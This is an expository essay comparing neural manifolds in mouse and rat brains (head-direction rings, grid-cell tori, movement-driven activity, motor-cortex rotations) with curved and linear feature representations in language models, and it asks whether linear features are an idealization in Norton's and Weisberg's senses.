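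The researchers used persistent homology to find the shape of the data. This method puts a ball around every data point and gradually enlarges the balls until they merge. Holes appear between the balls and later fill in. A hole that lasts over a wide range of ball sizes is probably a real feature of the data, while short-lived ones are usually accidents. In awake mice, the researchers found one long-lasting loop and no sign of a more complicated shape.

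The researchers then fitted a closed curve to the points and read off the position along it at each moment. This position closely matched the direction the mouse was facing, although the fit used no information about the head. In one session, the position on the curve accounted for about 94% of the covariation between neurons, compared with 75% for the measured head direction. The ring therefore seems to track the brain's estimate of direction, which can differ from the true one.

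During REM sleep, when the mice had no outside information about direction, the activity stayed on essentially the same ring and tended to return when it left. It drifted at random, visiting all angles about equally often, with no preferred stopping points. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues found seven separate calm regions in the weekday circle in Llama 3.1.

The observed drift was 20 to 50 times faster than a model with independent noise in each neuron predicted. Independent noise hardly moves the activity around the ring, because with $N$ neurons only about $1/N$ of the noise's variance points along the ring. The researchers concluded that the neurons receive a shared input that pushes the activity along the ring, as a signal about head turns would.

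In non-REM sleep, the ring became a cone. The angle still represented direction, and the distance from the tip represented the neurons' overall firing rate. The weekday plots by Engels and colleagues have a similar shape.

All of this is compatible with the single-neuron description. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* applies the same approach to another brain region, the postsubiculum. Tuning curves calculated from position on the ring were equivalent to those calculated from the real head direction, so researchers can translate one description into the other.

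### One variable can need many dimensions

Proponents of the population view often claim that neural activity is low-dimensional, which can mean either that a few variables describe it or that it lies in a subspace with few dimensions. One variable describes position on the head-direction ring, but the ring bends through so many dimensions that PCA often failed to find it.

The width of the tuning curves explains why. Suppose many neurons have identical bell-shaped tuning curves with standard deviation $\sigma$ (in radians), and their preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle. The principal components are then pairs of waves, a cosine and a sine that each go round $k$ times per turn of the head, and the variance in each pair is

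$$v_k \propto e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 30 degrees, capturing 95% of the variance takes three pairs, or six dimensions. If $\sigma$ is 10 degrees, it takes 16 dimensions. Both populations represent a single angle, so the number of principal components needed depends on how sharply the neurons are tuned as well as on how many variables they represent.

### A torus for position

Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells belong to groups called modules, and the patterns of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. If a rat walks exactly one spacing along an axis of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its starting firing rate. The same happens along a second axis, so the module's possible states of activity should form a torus, the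 surface of a ring doughnut.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this prediction with recordings of 7,671 neurons in three rats. They found six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each, and at first left out the cells that also responded to head direction. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and used a close relative of persistent homology to count the holes. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these four features while the rats looked for food on a square floor, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 copies of the data with randomly shifted spike times.

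The torus differs in shape from the floor, which is flat and has no holes. It also persisted on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the grid patterns of individual cells. Between the open floor and the track, each cell's preferred position on the torus moved by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells. In five of the six modules on the open floor, and four on the track, a spike carried more information about position on the torus than about position in the room.

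The results for sleep were less uniform. The torus appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module, with only 72 usable cells, didn't show it in either. In another, it was missing during slow-wave sleep until Gardner and colleagues divided the cells into three classes and found it in only one, the 69 cells that tend to fire in bursts. They had defined the classes by spike timing, not by how well the cells fitted the torus, so this is less like picking the cells that gave the desired answer.

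Spatial tuning may not be the only source of the torus. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) argue from real data and a simple model that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in the torus's appearance. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus or the hexagonal maps.

### Does a simple task produce a simple shape?

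Laboratory animals often do simple tasks, so a low-dimensional shape in their neural activity might reflect only the simplicity of the task. In *Embedding of low-dimensional sensory dynamics in recurrent networks*, O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella (2026) prove that a broad class of recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another, will generically form a smooth manifold that mirrors their input when that input is regular and has few dimensions. Like the circle of months in word embeddings, such a manifold is not evidence that the network computes with it.

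This objection mostly doesn't apply to the navigation results. The mice in the head-direction experiment varied their location, orientation, speed and rate of turning, which takes at least five numbers to describe, yet the activity lay on a one-dimensional ring. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the opposite mismatch, a two-dimensional torus in mice that were running on a wheel with their heads fixed in place. The recordings made during sleep involved no task.

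This is good evidence that connections within the brain maintain these shapes, but the shapes aren't completely rigid. According to the review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, head-direction and grid patterns can drift, distort or switch when sensory conditions change. When researchers make the visual scene turn at a different rate from a fly, the activity of the fly's compass neurons may follow the scene only partly, jump or become unstable.

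### When noise turned out to be movement

Neuroscientists often treated differences between a neuron's responses to the same picture as noise and averaged them away. For *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) filmed mice as the mice reported whether a sound or light came from the left or the right. The researchers then used a linear model to predict brain activity from the task, the movements it required, such as licking, and uninstructed movements, such as twitches of the face and whiskers.

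| Variables in the model | Cortex-wide activity: used alone | Cortex-wide activity: unique share | Single neurons: used alone | Single neurons: unique share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 17.6% | 2.9% | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| Instructed movements | 17.3% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% | 32.6% | 21.2% |
| All together | 41.2% | | 37.0% | |

The figures are shares of variance explained, and a group's unique share is how much less the full model explains without that group of variables. The cortex-wide results come from 11 mice, and the single-neuron results come from more than 13,000 neurons in 10 mice. Mice tend to make certain movements at certain points in the task, so the groups overlap, and the shares they explain when used alone add up to more than the full model's share.

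This overlap also affects averages. In one part of motor cortex, average activity rose smoothly during each trial, as it might if a decision were building up. Musall and colleagues split the rise into parts explained by the stimulus, by uninstructed movements that increased while the mouse waited, and by the approach of licking. Averages of a language model's activations can mix causes in the same way. For example, the average for all tokens 42 characters into a line includes the effects of anything else those tokens have in common.

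The results were very similar with a harder task and with a model that left out the continuous video measurements. In separate work that supports the general finding, *Movement and Performance Explain Widespread Cortical Activity in a Visual Detection Task* (2020) reports that a linear model explained 33% to 55% of the variance in cortical activity, with movements among the largest factors.

Also in 2019, neuroscientists published recordings of more than 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice, many of them made in darkness. To separate signal from noise, they divided the neurons into two groups and looked for patterns that rose and fell in both. Noise that is independent in each neuron can't produce such patterns. The two groups shared 97% of the variance in the strongest pattern and about half in the fiftieth.

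Facial movements accounted for about 21% of the total variance and 31% of the shared variance. More than two-thirds of the shared variance therefore had no known cause, though it was clearly not independent noise.

When the mice saw pictures, the response added to this ongoing activity instead of replacing it. The dimensions representing pictures and those representing behaviour shared only one direction. This is close to what Olah calls composition as addition. Within the picture dimensions, each picture had its own direction, but the length of the response varied from one showing to the next. The mouse's facial movements partly predicted that length (a correlation of 0.61). The direction kept its meaning as the length varied, unlike in the recurrent networks that store a token's position as scale. But the length also depended on what the mouse was doing, so it didn't simply measure how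 strongly the picture was present.

Movement doesn't explain all neural activity. In the mouse's cingulate cortex, *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* finds signals about previous trials that posture and movement don't fully explain. In flies, *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* describes what remains after subtracting activity that correlates with behaviour. This remainder has many dimensions and reflects small clusters of neighbouring neurons, which may correspond to genetically defined cell types. So what looked like noise included both a widespread signal about movement and local activity in small groups of cells.

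### Rotations in motor cortex

Neurons in motor cortex respond in confusing ways when a monkey reaches for something. In 2012, Mark Churchland and colleagues proposed that the population as a whole behaves more simply. As the Simons Foundation (2020) explains this view, the population is a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule determines how activity develops from its starting point. In a rotational system, the rule is

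$$\dot{\mathbf{x}} = M\mathbf{x},\qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -\omega\\ \omega & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the population's state in a plane and $\dot{\mathbf{x}}$ is its rate of change. The change is always at right angles to the state, so the state circles the origin at speed $\omega$. Churchland and colleagues developed a method called jPCA, which takes the first six principal components, fits a rule of this kind and plots the plane with the strongest rotation. The activity rotated in the same direction for many different reaches.

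Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, suggest a more ordinary explanation. If one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle. More generally, a population will appear to rotate if its neurons always peak in the same order. They reanalysed Churchland's data on 218 neurons and 108 types of reach and found such an order, which persisted with some variation across the reaches.

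They then simulated 218 neurons unrelated to movement. Each neuron peaked one millisecond after the one before, with a random strength for each type of reach. jPCA returned noise at first, but it produced circles when the whole sequence started later for half of the reaches. It produced no circles when all the neurons peaked together, even with different starting times.

The initial failure shows that jPCA doesn't find circles in everything. By default, the method subtracts the average response across all reaches, so it detects only rotations in the differences between them. After this subtraction, a shared firing order can produce circles if its timing varies across reaches, but not on its own. Churchland's group also found the rotations in motor and premotor cortex but not in the neighbouring supplementary motor area.

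One way to make progress is to compare real data with artificial data that preserve simpler properties, such as the tuning of individual neurons. The editorial *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* discusses a method for doing this. The artificial data can also rotate, so the real data have to rotate more.

Another test is whether the proposed rule is useful. *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* fits dynamical rules to single reaches and uses them to improve noisy estimates of the population's state. The fitted rules were similar from day to day, which suggests that they didn't just reflect noise. They also included a strong decay towards rest, so the dynamics were not purely rotational. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Lebedev, Kuzmina and Kriukov, 2024)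 attributes the rotations to waves of activity passing through the population.

The reanalysis shows that the rotation is weak evidence for Churchland's proposal, because simpler accounts also predict it. It doesn't refute the proposal, since a dynamical system could itself produce a wave or a fixed firing order. The horseshoes that PCA finds in ordered data raise a similar problem, but here the rotation is in the data and the dispute is about its cause.

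### How far the precedent carries over

*The Transmitter*'s "Universality of geometric computation in brains, machines" (2026) argues that safe AI will require scientific laws and that evidence from the brain suggests such laws exist. That evidence supports a narrower claim, because the brain's clearest manifolds represent direction and position, which change continuously as an animal moves and which researchers knew to look for. These manifolds give some reason to expect curved representations of character counts or years in neural networks, but hardly any reason to expect them for John Coltrane or trade tariffs.

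The mechanism may not carry over either. The best explanation for the head-direction ring is that neurons repeatedly excite and inhibit one another until their activity settles on it. A transformer passes each token's activation through each layer only once, so it has no such loop. The calm regions around each weekday in Llama resemble stable states, but something other than repeated feedback must produce them.

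Researchers have far better access to artificial networks than to brains. The part of the thalamus with the head-direction ring has several thousand neurons, but the 2019 recordings captured at most a few dozen per session and could not have revealed any additional structure smaller than the noise. In a language model, researchers can read every number at every layer, set an activation to any point on or off a curve, and see exactly what changes. Neuroscientists had to rely on sleep and unusual tracks partly because they couldn't do this.

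Complete access doesn't remove the ambiguity, however, because perfect recordings of all ten place cells on the track would still fit both descriptions. Progress on the ring and torus came from situations where the outside world no longer forced the neurons into the expected patterns. A similar test might work for Haiku's character count. Inserting "@@" into a line disrupts the attention heads that do the counting, and researchers could check whether the resulting activation still lies on the curve. If it does, the network itself probably keeps the count on the curve. If the ten latents instead switch on in combinations that no ordinary line produces, they are more independent than the curve implies.

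The lesson about noise applies only partly to language models. Musall and colleagues showed that variation can look random because nobody has measured what it depends on. The same could be true of the remainder that sparse dictionaries leave. But neuroscientists can tell signal from chance by checking whether a pattern recurs across trials or across separate groups of neurons. In a deterministic language model, that check can't separate signal from the SAE's mistakes, because everything in the remainder recurs.

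## Are linear features an idealization, and if so, of what kind?

Physicists often describe a falling object as if there were no air. The description is false, but they know where it goes wrong and how to correct it. Linear features might be a useful falsehood of the same kind. That depends on what they are meant to describe and on whether correcting the description improves predictions.

### A body falling through air

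In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) distinguishes approximations from idealizations, which scientists often treat as the same. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the system being studied, while an *idealization* is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first.

Norton's example is a body of unit mass falling through a medium that resists it slightly. Its speed $v$ obeys

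$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g - kv$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ measures the friction. If the body starts from rest, its speed at time $t$ is

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \frac{gk^2t^3}{6} - \cdots$$

Early in the fall, the first term, $gt$, is a close approximation of the real body's speed. The same term gives the exact speed of an imaginary body falling in a vacuum, and that imaginary body is the idealization.

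With $g = 9.8$ and $k = 0.1$, the true speed after one second is 9.3259 metres per second. The first term gives 9.8, the first two give 9.31 and the first three give 9.3263, so the prediction improves as we add terms to account for air resistance. This works only while resistance has a small effect. After 30 seconds the true speed is 93, and adding the second term changes the prediction from 294 to −147, which would mean the body is moving upwards.

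A good approximation doesn't always come with an idealization. An exponential curve approximates the growth of a colony of bacteria, although it almost never gives a whole number of bacteria. The relative error shrinks as the colony grows, but an infinite colony can't serve as the idealization, because it is already infinite and so can't grow.

An idealization may also work for some properties and fail for others. In another of Norton's examples, we can use a clay brick to learn how a wooden block stacks, but not how it floats.

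### Three reasons to accept a false description

Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, uses the word more broadly, for any deliberate distortion in a scientific theory. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that the three kinds have different justifications:

- *Galilean* idealization simplifies a problem to make it solvable, and scientists expect to put the missing parts back later. The body in a vacuum is an example.
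- *Minimalist* idealization keeps only the few causes that matter most. Scientists don't plan to put the rest back, because more detail wouldn't explain the phenomenon any better.
- *Multiple-models* idealization uses several models that contradict one another, because no single model serves every purpose.

If an idealization is Galilean, relaxing its false assumptions should improve its predictions. Realists like this test because if adding air resistance in the obvious place better predicts how an object falls, the simpler model was probably right about gravity.

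The test can be hard to carry out. Knuuttila and Morgan's *Deidealization* studies the problems modelers run into when they try, and *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models can't be divided into accurate and distorted parts. The linear representation hypothesis shares some of this difficulty, because it rules nothing out without a limit on the number of dimensions per feature.

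### The weak claim and the strong claim

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, split the linear representation hypothesis into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that networks represent some features as directions. The strong claim is that they represent everything this way, so a network's whole computation consists of operations on these directions. Smith thought there was good evidence for the weak claim but that the strong claim was probably false.

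The weak claim can be true, so it doesn't need to be an idealization. Only someone who uses linear features as an account of the whole network has to explain why the exceptions don't matter.

Smith also separated both claims from the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. A network might compute entirely with directions, some of which make sense only as steps in a calculation, like the variable a program uses to count how many times it has repeated a loop. We would learn very little about such a direction from a list of the texts that activate it.

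The main argument against the strong claim comes from Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without any part of it representing that fact. A chess program that ranks one move above another by searching hundreds of possible continuations may have no component that represents "this move is better" until the search is over. Similarly, a network could use many small circuits to follow the rule for how knights move, with no feature for the rule itself. And finding a feature for Arabic text would not by itself tell us whether the network recognises Arabic by its alphabet alone or also by its grammar.

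This shows that the strong claim could easily be false, but not that language models contain knowledge of this kind. The onion code is still the best example of a mechanism that fixed directions describe badly, and researchers have found it only in small recurrent networks.

Defenders of linearity can give up the claim that features are one-dimensional and keep the rest of their view. Olah's version requires only that features add and scale, which curved features can do. In Weisberg's terms, this treats linearity as a minimalist idealization. It keeps addition, which explains why researchers can analyse a layer's effect on each feature separately, and leaves out the number of dimensions per feature as a detail.

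Researchers who take curves as the units can also treat single directions as a simplified description of the curves. Norton discusses a similar move in the history of physics. Eighteenth-century theories explained heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. An antirealist therefore says that "caloric" referred to nothing. A realist can say that it referred to heat, and that the theory succeeds when heat and work are not converted into each other. Likewise, a latent for character counts of 35 to 55 could refer to a stretch of the character-count curve, even if the network has no separate unit for it.

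A smooth curve can also be an idealization. Drawing one through seven weekdays is like using an exponential curve to model a colony of seven bacteria. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate calm regions in Llama's weekday circle, with little sign that the model uses the points between them. A character count with 150 values has much smaller gaps, so a smooth curve should describe it much better.

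### Relaxing the assumptions one at a time

The usual hypothesis makes four assumptions, and the evidence from earlier experiments is different for each.

Dropping the assumption that features are one-dimensional has clearly improved some predictions, as with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to a model's representations of numbers. But such corrections don't always capture what matters. When Todd and colleagues trained an ideal helix into Llama 3.1, the model's line breaks improved, but the helix accounted for little of the improvement.

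Relaxing sparsity also seems to help. In Koriagin and colleagues' tests, the SAE that used the most latents per token left the least variance unexplained, though it was also a different type of SAE. This success is weaker, because a dictionary allowed enough latents per token could reconstruct anything.

Researchers could read onion codes much better once they stopped assuming that a direction means the same thing at every magnitude, but nobody has shown a similar gain in a transformer.

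Completeness, the assumption that linear features account for the whole activation, is the hardest to relax usefully. Adding the unexplained remainder back restores a model's predictions, but only because it restores the original activation. This is like correcting the formula $gt$ for a falling object's speed by adding the true speed minus $gt$.

So linear features pass the Galilean test for some concepts, mostly numerical ones. Even for these, researchers have had to find a separate curve for each concept, usually after deciding which concept to look for, whereas the same air resistance term corrects the prediction for any falling body that obeys Norton's equation.

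### Describing activations or describing computations

Norton's definitions require a target, which for a sparse dictionary could be either a layer's activations or what the network does with them. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find *features of the activations* instead of *features of the model*. On one definition, features of the activations are the parts that give the shortest description of the activations, and features of the model are the parts that let the network's computation be drawn as a graph with the fewest connections.

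They give four examples of how the two can come apart:

- A model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats them as unrelated. Its activations still contain the curve, although it never uses it.
- A model covers a curve with 100 directions, placed close together where its task demands precision. An SAE with 500 latents divides the curve differently, because the activations don't show where precision matters.
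- A model reads colour and shape separately. Describing a red square with "red" and "square" takes two active latents, but an SAE with a single latent for "red square" needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours combinations that the model doesn't use.
- Ten neurons together compute $x^2$, and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives the answer. Nothing in the ten activations marks out that sum, so PCA or an SAE will probably find other directions.

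The problem in the last example is worse in a realistic network. If 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function, the activations would contain many by-products. These might look interpretable, since each would respond to inputs related to one of the functions.

Commenters replied that researchers can intervene on a direction and see whether the output changes. This answers the example of the unused curve well, and many of the best-supported findings about circles and character counts come from interventions. It answers the other examples less well. Removing the "red square" latent would change the output of a model that uses "red" and "square" separately, so the experiment would show that the latent affects the output, but not that it is one of the model's own units.

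Another commenter argued that it doesn't matter whether the model uses "red square" or "red" and "square", because researchers only need to translate its concepts into human ones. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which also contain all the information in some arrangement. They think the whole task is to find the arrangement the model uses. They accept that their argument isn't a proof and point to methods that use more of the network, such as dictionaries trained across several layers or direct decomposition of the weights.

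A network might also have no single list of features to find. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose directions stand for attributes such as size and furriness, so that an elephant is a combination of attributes. One circuit looks up facts about elephants and reads the elephant direction, while another predicts allergies and reads the "furry" direction. We can write the activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding the two sums would count everything twice. Each dictionary makes only one of the circuits look simple, because a dictionary of animals connects the allergy circuit to nearly every animal and a dictionary of attributes makes the elephant circuit complicated.

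In this example, the model stores the elephant as a combination of attributes, but one of the circuits depends on that exact combination. Critics who say that the elephant is only shorthand for its attributes, and that the attributes are the real units, are therefore right about storage but not about that circuit. Although the example is hypothetical, it uses only one-dimensional, linearly readable features, so a network could satisfy most of the usual hypothesis and still not have one correct dictionary.

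### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Realists often argue that if SAEs reconstruct activations well and people can understand the latents, then the latents probably have something to do with the network's units. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this argument by training SAEs on networks with no learned units.

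They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, together with copies that had randomized weights. For each SAE, they had a language model describe 100 latents based on the text that activated them. The language model then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples had activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. Reconstruction quality was also similar for trained and random networks in many settings.

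The likely source of this success is the text itself, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

This is the same sparse sum with different directions. A real layer also contains nonlinear steps, but in the researchers' small simulations, random layers kept the inputs sparse and sometimes made them sparser.

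In the later layers of trained networks, SAE latents responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in random networks they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that the standard scores can't show that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

The result weakens the inference from a good score to a claim about what the network learned. It doesn't refute the linear description itself, because a sparse sum may describe a random network's activations quite accurately. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such findings with a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. They recommend testing every explanation against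 explicit alternatives. A random network is one such alternative, and it can't reproduce the experiments in which changing Haiku's character count made the model break a line, because it hasn't learned where lines should break.

### A return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers proposed a different set of units, the network's own neurons. The output of an MLP layer is, apart from a constant in some models,

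$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

where $a_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the fixed direction it writes. Unlike an SAE's reconstruction, this sum is exact. Distortion enters only when researchers describe what each neuron does or leave some neurons out.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons because it misread the evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and models, and to a pattern in how neurons develop.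 One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had unrelated meanings.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed up with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few small MLPs, called experts, chosen from a larger set. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model used these to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, text that activated a neuron from random text. Activations simulated from the descriptions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. These results fit the finding by Arora and colleagues that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

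*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons output instead of what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt is about who wrote one of the Gospels, so unrelated inputs lead to the same output. The study found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

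These results make neurons look much better than they did in 2023, but whether neurons are easy to read depends on the model and the measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that principal components explain AlexNet, an older image network, better than its neurons do. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token with the rise in loss held at 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-MLP models.

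The 286,000 neurons are a lot to read for one token, at about 4,600 for each of the model's 62 layers. An SAE typically describes one layer with 32 to 100 latents. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the SAE leaves out much more of the activation, but it shows how many more units the neuron account uses to achieve its accuracy.

The count of 320 neurons also left out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, though 12% were enough when they were all ranked in a single pool. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens among experts. Grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues used sorts tokens differently, so this criticism may not apply to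 it.

The neuron account also leaves a remainder, which includes the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed, the 27% of recoverable damage that their descriptions didn't repair, and the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata reports as not yet understood. Some of this may come from imperfect descriptions, just as some SAE error comes from imperfect dictionaries. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on where researchers draw the line between one job and two. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the further worry that the results depend on which prompts researchers use, even though they study networks largely to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

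Curves are also a problem for treating neurons as the units. A list could correctly describe what each of Llama 3.1's addition neurons responds to and still omit that the angle of their summed outputs gives the answer's last digit. Even an exact list of parts doesn't show which parts belong together. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that deciding how to divide a network into circuits is the central difficulty, not a detail to settle later.

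### Which kind fits best?

Linear features, taken as a complete account of a network, are an idealization in Norton's sense because they exactly describe another system, the same network with its activations replaced by an SAE's reconstructions. Researchers can build and run this system, so they can measure how far it departs from the original. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer made a language model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed with the general point but noted that it is difficult to convert a rise in loss into computing power.

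The altered network is like Norton's clay brick. It can show which concepts are present in a passage, but it doesn't reliably show how well the original network predicts text. The 2.9% rise in loss from removing weak neurons might also look larger if we expressed it in terms of computing power.

Different defenders of linear features need to draw on different justifications in Weisberg's list. Peng and colleagues believe that exact atoms exist, so they can treat today's dictionaries as Galilean simplifications that should improve with size and the right sparsity. Someone who thinks curves are the units can also treat single directions as Galilean simplifications, with curvature to be added later. Olah's emphasis on addition is minimalist, and so is a description of neurons that includes only their strongest activations and main functions.

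Multiple-models idealization currently fits the field as a whole best. Researchers needed latents, curves and individual attention heads to explain different parts of how Haiku breaks lines. Not all descriptions are equally good, though, because interventions can show that a network doesn't use a particular curve or direction.

The Galilean view would be more convincing if someone built a dictionary of curves that left less of the activations unexplained than single directions do, and predicted the effects of interventions better, for concepts nobody had chosen in advance. But if real networks resemble the one with animals and attributes, even a perfect method would find more than one dictionary, because different circuits would use different features of the same activation.
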